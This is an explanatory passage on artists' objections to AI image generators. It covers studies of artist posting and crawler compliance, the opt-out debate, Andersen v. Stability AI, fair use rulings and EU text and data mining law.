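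Lin, a researcher at the University of Toronto, measured whether artists then posted less. The study compares 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls by hand and have less to fear from an image generator. DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none of them labelled any work as AI-made. Lin modelled the expected number of works $y_{it}$ that artist $i$ posts in month $t$ as

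$$E[y_{it}] = \exp(\beta \cdot \text{Post}_t \cdot \text{Digital}_i + \delta_i + \delta_t)$$

$\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from November 2022 onwards and 0 before, and $\text{Digital}_i$ is 1 for digital artists and 0 for craft artists. The term $\delta_i$ accounts for some artists being more prolific than others, and $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone in a given month. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much digital artists' output changed relative to craft artists' after the launch. Lin estimated it at −0.24, and since $e^{-0.24}$ is about 0.79, digital artists posted 21% fewer works than if they had followed the craft artists' trend. They had averaged 1.43 works a month, so each typically posted about one fewer picture every three months. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of 10% to 19%, and not all of them were statistically significant.

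The 21% fall is relative to craft artists, who posted slightly more after the launch, so the digital artists' own output probably fell by less. But some artists had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, and leaving them out makes the fall look smaller than it was.

Lin also checked 1,467 artists who posted on Instagram too and found no significant change there. This suggests that digital artists were still making pictures but keeping some of them off DeviantArt, though it doesn't show why. They may have objected to the training, to DreamUp itself, or to the AI images around their work. Views and downloads per picture didn't fall significantly, which counts against the idea that AI images had taken their audience. The original default can't be the whole explanation, because it lasted two days and Lin followed the artists for 14 months. If the lack of consent bothered them, changing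 the default didn't win them back.

### The case for opting out, and Ortiz's reply

During the ArtStation protest, Stability AI announced that artists could exclude their work from the training of Stable Diffusion 3. It would work with Spawning, an organisation founded by the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon. Artists would search for their pictures on Spawning's site, haveibeentrained.com, and select the ones to exclude. Dryhurst told MIT Technology Review (*Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion*, 2022) that artists had "around a couple of weeks" to opt out. He hoped the service would make up for the lack of clear rules until regulation or industry standards arrived, and said artists would later be able to opt in too.

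Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who has worked on films including *Black Panther* and *Doctor Strange*, rejected the offer. She sat on the board of the Concept Art Association, which represents artists in the entertainment industry. She told MIT Technology Review that if artists have to opt out, every artist in the world is "automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work. The association was meanwhile raising $270,000 to hire a lobbyist in Washington and press for changes to copyright, privacy and labour law. Ortiz later became a plaintiff in Andersen v. Stability AI.

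Loish didn't go as far as demanding that anyone destroy a model. She wanted artists to be asked for consent and paid, but Spawning's service met neither condition. Artists had to opt out to refuse permission, and those who stayed in received nothing.

The case for opt-out is mostly about cost. At ten cents each, licences for Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images would have cost $16 million, on top of the work of finding the owners. An artist with 500 pictures in the set would have received $50, so payments would have to be much higher to make a difference to artists. A university group or a small company couldn't pay even the $16 million, and an opt-in rule might leave the field to large firms with money or picture libraries of their own. Some economic theory also supports opt-out. Lin cites a model by Yang and Zhang in which strict copyright slows AI development and leaves society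 worse off when training data is plentiful.

Ortiz and Loish could reply that developers still need permission even when asking for it is expensive, and that a developer who can't afford 160 million images can use fewer. Opting out also places a burden on artists, who have to hear about each dataset, find their pictures in it and repeat the process for the next company. Dryhurst's two weeks ran into the Christmas holidays. Training data may also become scarcer if artists respond as they did on DeviantArt. The worry about large firms is harder to dismiss, because a consent rule would help companies that already own a lot of pictures, but it doesn't explain why illustrators should subsidise the smaller competitors.

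### Whether crawlers obey

The best recent evidence on compliance concerns robots.txt, a file that gives crawlers instructions for a whole website, rather than the NoAI tag. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two websites that told AI crawlers to stay away. Over six months, nine crawlers visited and seven obeyed, including those that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. Compliance was much worse among 23 smaller crawlers that fetch pages for chatbot apps, 20 of which never checked the file. Only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites used the NoAI tag.

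Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists. Nearly all wanted some way to block crawlers, but 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt, and those who kept their portfolios on ArtStation couldn't have edited the file anyway. Squarespace, another popular host for artists, offered a single button to block AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 artists in the study who used the service had turned it on. This supports the protesters' complaint about the default, since most people don't change a setting they don't know about.

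Many artists in the survey used Glaze, a tool that alters a picture so that a model trained on it fails to imitate the artist's style. Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago, who co-wrote the study, helped create Glaze, partly with Ortiz's work in mind (Wakelee-Lynch (2023), in *AI's Impact on Artists*). Loish's main complaint was that companies trained on artists' files, which Glaze doesn't prevent.

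Some platforms have since begun to block crawlers as well as asking them to stay away. In July 2026 Patreon, where Loish earns part of her income, announced that it was blocking known AI training crawlers across its site, 404 Media reported. That August, Epic sold ArtStation to KitBash, which runs 3D art platforms. Within a month KitBash had turned NoAI on by default for old and new work and, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*, was working with the security company Cloudflare to block known crawlers. KitBash conceded that nobody can make public pictures impossible to scrape. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, found artists' reactions divided between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late".

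KitBash still allows AI images on ArtStation. When an artist asked on X why the site didn't simply ban them, ArtStation replied that it was working out how to handle "complex workflows" and promised better discovery tools (Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art*).

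## Andersen v. Stability AI and the fair use defence

The argument about consent reached a federal court in San Francisco in January 2023, a month after the ArtStation protest, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. They brought a class action, asking to represent everyone in the same position. Judge William Orrick has ruled twice on which claims can go forward, but not on whether training an image generator is fair use.

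The artists made four main claims:

- Stability copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion.
- Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of those pictures, so a company that distributes the model is distributing their art.
- Every image the program makes is a derivative work of the training images. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, like the film of a novel, and the copyright owner controls it.
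- The companies used artists' names to sell their products.

Loish objects mainly to the copying. Her phrase "literally integrated" would also fit the claim about compressed copies if she could show that the model contains her paintings.

### What Orrick dismissed in October 2023

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit early, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Orrick called the artists' complaint "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He dismissed most of the complaint but let the artists rewrite it.

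Only Andersen's claim against Stability for copying her pictures survived. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims for good because neither had registered any work with the US Copyright Office. American law requires registration before the owner of an American work can sue. Andersen had registered 16 collections and could sue only over those. The companies wanted her to list the exact pictures they had supposedly used, but Orrick accepted her search results from haveibeentrained.com, given the scale of LAION's scraping.

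The copying claim against DeviantArt failed because the artists' complaint attributed the scraping to LAION and Stability. Their claim against Midjourney rested on little more than a remark by its head, David Holz, about training on "a big scrape of the internet".

Orrick couldn't tell what the artists meant by compressed copies. In some places they described stored pictures, and in others a mathematical way of reconstructing them. He told them to define the term and give facts to support it.

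The derivative-work claim was weaker still, because the artists had conceded that no output was likely to be "a close match" for any particular training image, and Orrick doubted that a picture could be derivative of another without resembling it. He also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright. The artists hadn't shown that any of the companies had used the artists' names in advertising. They also said they weren't suing over users typing names into prompts, the practice that had bothered Rutkowski in 2022.

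### What survived in August 2024

The artists tried again in November 2023. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) added seven plaintiffs, including Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. Loish is not among the ten plaintiffs, and she probably isn't in the main classes either, because those are limited to people and companies "nationalized or domiciled in the United States".

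Registration still limited the claims, because only six of the ten artists had registered their work before the original suit. Ortiz, the best-known campaigner in the group, registered hers afterwards, so she has a copyright claim against Runway but none against Stability. As a foreign artist, Loish generally wouldn't need to register before suing in the US, but without prompt registration she couldn't claim statutory damages, the fixed sums per work that make many copyright suits worth bringing.

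The plaintiffs' lawyers supported the claim about compressed copies by quoting Emad Mostaque's boast that the model "can recreate any of those" training images. They also relied on the extraction experiment by Nicholas Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, which the court calls the Carlini study. DeviantArt answered that the study had found few near-copies even among the most-duplicated images, and argued that the model couldn't plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' work.

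Orrick declined to settle that argument without evidence. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he let copyright claims proceed against all four companies. He did not consider it an obstacle, at that stage, that a model might contain pictures as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He also allowed the claim that Stability and Runway had induced users to infringe by giving the model away. Stability attributed the occasional reproduction of a training image to a glitch, while the artists said the program was designed to work that way.

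By then the artists had mostly dropped the theory that every output is derivative, and they used outputs chiefly as evidence of what the models contained. Orrick dismissed their claim that training had stripped signatures and captions from their work, because they hadn't alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's picture. He also dismissed the contract claim against DeviantArt, since nothing in its terms stopped the site from using a model that others had trained on its members' art.

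Orrick decided only that the artists' claims were plausible, not that the companies had broken the law. Several times, he put off the harder questions until both sides had produced evidence.

### Midjourney's lists of artists

The claim about names also survived, but only against Midjourney and on a new legal basis. Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye sued under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, arguing that Midjourney had falsely implied their endorsement and profited from imitations of the distinctive look that buyers recognise as theirs.

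Their main exhibit was a list of about 4,700 artists that Holz had posted on the chat platform Discord in February 2022 and promoted as a guide to the styles Midjourney could produce. The complaint also quotes Midjourney's old advice on prompts, which recommended Rutkowski by name and suggested "A temple by Greg Rutkowski and Ross Tran". According to the artists' lawyers, Midjourney deleted those pages two weeks after the original suit.

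This evidence supports the endorsement claim better than a claim over style. The lawyers describe Rutkowski's look as "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", which fits many fantasy painters. Orrick quoted a legal treatise saying that courts almost never give an artist's style trademark protection, but he wanted to see the evidence before deciding.

A longer list drew a stronger reaction at the end of December 2023, when the artist Jon Lam shared the court exhibit online and a spreadsheet called "Midjourney Style List" spread with it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I* distinguishes the exhibit's 4,700 names from the roughly 16,000 that the spreadsheet lists as "proposed additions". Many people treated both as lists of artists whose work Midjourney had trained on, though The Art Newspaper (2024) qualified the claim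 with "allegedly".

An artist's name on a list doesn't prove that Midjourney trained on their work. Holz said on Discord that the names came from Wikipedia and Magic: The Gathering, which suggests that Midjourney was collecting words users might type, not listing the artists in its training data. Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public* reports that the spreadsheet includes video game software and a six-year-old who made a drawing for a hospital fundraiser. Holz's remark about scraping the internet is stronger evidence of training on artists' work than either list, and it applies equally to artists who aren't named.

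Creative Bloq's *Leaked Midjourney artist database could be a moment of reckoning* quotes Loish's objection to the use of her art in AI databases, but that doesn't establish that she is on either list. Being on the 4,700-name list could matter to her because the proposed class of artists named by Midjourney, unlike the main classes, isn't limited to Americans. It covers anyone on that list whose name users typed into Midjourney prompts.

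### Where the case stands

By the autumn of 2026 the two sides were preparing expert reports. Orrick had planned to hear the fair use arguments in November 2026, but he has since postponed the hearing at the artists' request, most recently over Stability's opposition. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new date as 29 September 2027. Orrick will then consider whether the artists can represent a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays. As of October 2026 there was no trial date and no reported settlement.

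### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the company must prove it. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

The companies argue that their purpose was different from displaying or selling the originals, because they copied pictures to learn what pictures have in common and to make new ones. Stability, Runway and DeviantArt also claimed fair use in October 2026 against EVOX, a company suing over about 104,000 car photographs. They added that the outputs copied only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)).

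In response, rightsholders cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Warhol Foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The court held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph, and that Warhol's changes weren't enough for the purpose factor to favour the foundation. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that the decision undermines the older cases on which AI companies rely. The decision ought to worry makers of image generators in particular, since many people use these tools to make the kinds of book covers and character designs that illustrators sell. But Warhol worked from one identifiable photograph, and most generated images don't have a source like that.

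The nature of the work favours the artists, because copyright protects paintings more strongly than factual material, but this factor rarely decides a case.

The amount copied seems to weigh against the companies, which copied whole pictures. Judges have sometimes allowed copying of whole works when the public sees very little of the copied work. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books because its search tool showed only snippets. DeviantArt made a similar argument to Orrick, pointing to the size of the dataset and the artists' apparent inability to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce their work. The memorization experiments are relevant to this argument because a model that reproduces a whole training image shows the public more than a snippet.

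Market harm is the most important dispute for illustrators. The artists' lawyers argue that customers can now type an artist's name instead of commissioning a picture. They report that the top search result for McKernan's name had become an image someone made by using that name in Midjourney. The companies' best reply is that copyright protects an artist from copies of a picture but not from competition by new pictures in the same style. The Copyright Alliance also counts lost licence fees as harm, since some developers already pay for training material. That argument risks being circular, because a developer owes an artist a fee only if it needed permission.

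### The rulings on books

In June 2025 two other judges in Orrick's district ruled on fair use within two days of each other, both in cases about books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models was fair use, but that its library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria then ruled for Meta in a suit by 13 authors. Both judges refused to count the loss of licence fees for training as market harm. Willkie (2026) describes both orders.

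The law firm Fenwick points out that Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about competition from AI writing that doesn't copy anyone's text. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write could lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this comparison missed the point, because one person with a language model can produce endless competing works with very little effort. He expected evidence that such works were flooding the market to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the authors had hardly any such evidence.

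Alsup's comparison repeats the inspiration argument, and Chhabria's reasoning is more convincing. The comparison works if the only question is whether learning from a book is legitimate. But market harm depends on how much competing work the learning produces and how quickly, and a generator has little in common with a classroom in either respect.

The US Copyright Office took a view similar to Chhabria's in its May 2025 report on AI training, which doesn't bind judges. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that using huge numbers of works commercially to make competing material goes beyond established fair use, especially when the developer obtained them illegally. It also accepted that imitating a style can harm an artist's market even when no output copies a particular work. Earlier in 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross Intelligence's fair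 use defence for using a legal research service's material to build a competitor, but Ross's product didn't generate text.

Most of these disputes are about text, and Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) warns that both June rulings are narrow and depend on their facts. In 2024, Orrick had already described image generators as "materially different" from Meta's language models. Illustrators may find it easier to prove market harm than the 13 authors did, because users ask for particular artists by name and some sell the results. They have less to gain from the piracy argument, because Stability's training pictures came largely from the open web, while the claims Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle were over a pirated library.

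### Whether it was a "blatant breach"

Loish's phrase is a legal opinion on a question the courts haven't settled. If her pictures were in Stability's subset, it's reasonably safe to say that Stability copied them without a licence. Whether that was a breach depends on fair use, and since two federal judges might excuse it, it isn't a blatant one.

Loish's suspicion that companies use "fair use" as a cover has stronger support, at least to the extent that Stability told Congress its training was fair use before any court had ruled on it. If she sued, her best evidence would probably be AI images that sellers offered under her name, like those found in the Adobe Stock searches. She would still have to link those images to the defendant's generator and show that they reduced her sales.

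### Text and data mining in Europe

Loish lives in the Netherlands, and EU law has no general fair use defence. But the applicable copyright law depends on where the copying happens, so Stability could still raise that defence against her over pictures it copied in the United States. European rules apply to copying in Europe, including copying by LAION, which is based in Hamburg and downloaded images itself to check that they matched their captions.

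A 2019 EU directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material). The research exception lets universities and other non-profit research organisations copy works they can lawfully access, and artists can't opt out of it. The general exception lets anyone, including companies, copy such works unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. For work posted online, the reservation should be machine-readable. EU law therefore includes the opt-out system that Ortiz and Loish rejected.

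The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules by suing LAION for downloading one of his stock photographs. The regional court in Hamburg ruled against him in September 2024, applying the research exception because LAION is a nonprofit and gives its datasets away, even though companies also use them. The higher court dismissed his appeal in December 2025 and held that the general exception applied too. The stock site's terms prohibited automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary English, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could interpret such a notice in 2021.

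That reasoning is bad for Loish. LAION released LAION-5B before ArtStation introduced the NoAI tag in December 2022, so her pictures there couldn't have carried the tag when LAION collected its links. Unless she or another site had posted a machine-readable reservation, LAION's copying was probably lawful under the general exception. But the Hamburg case concerned making a dataset, and lawyers still disagree about whether the exception covers training a commercial generator.

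European courts have also disagreed over whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v. Stability AI that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it doesn't store the pictures. The court did find Stability liable for some trademark infringement, which Mills (2026) emphasises in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that the text and data mining exceptions didn't excuse this. Loish could use the Munich reasoning only if someone got a model to reproduce one of her paintings.
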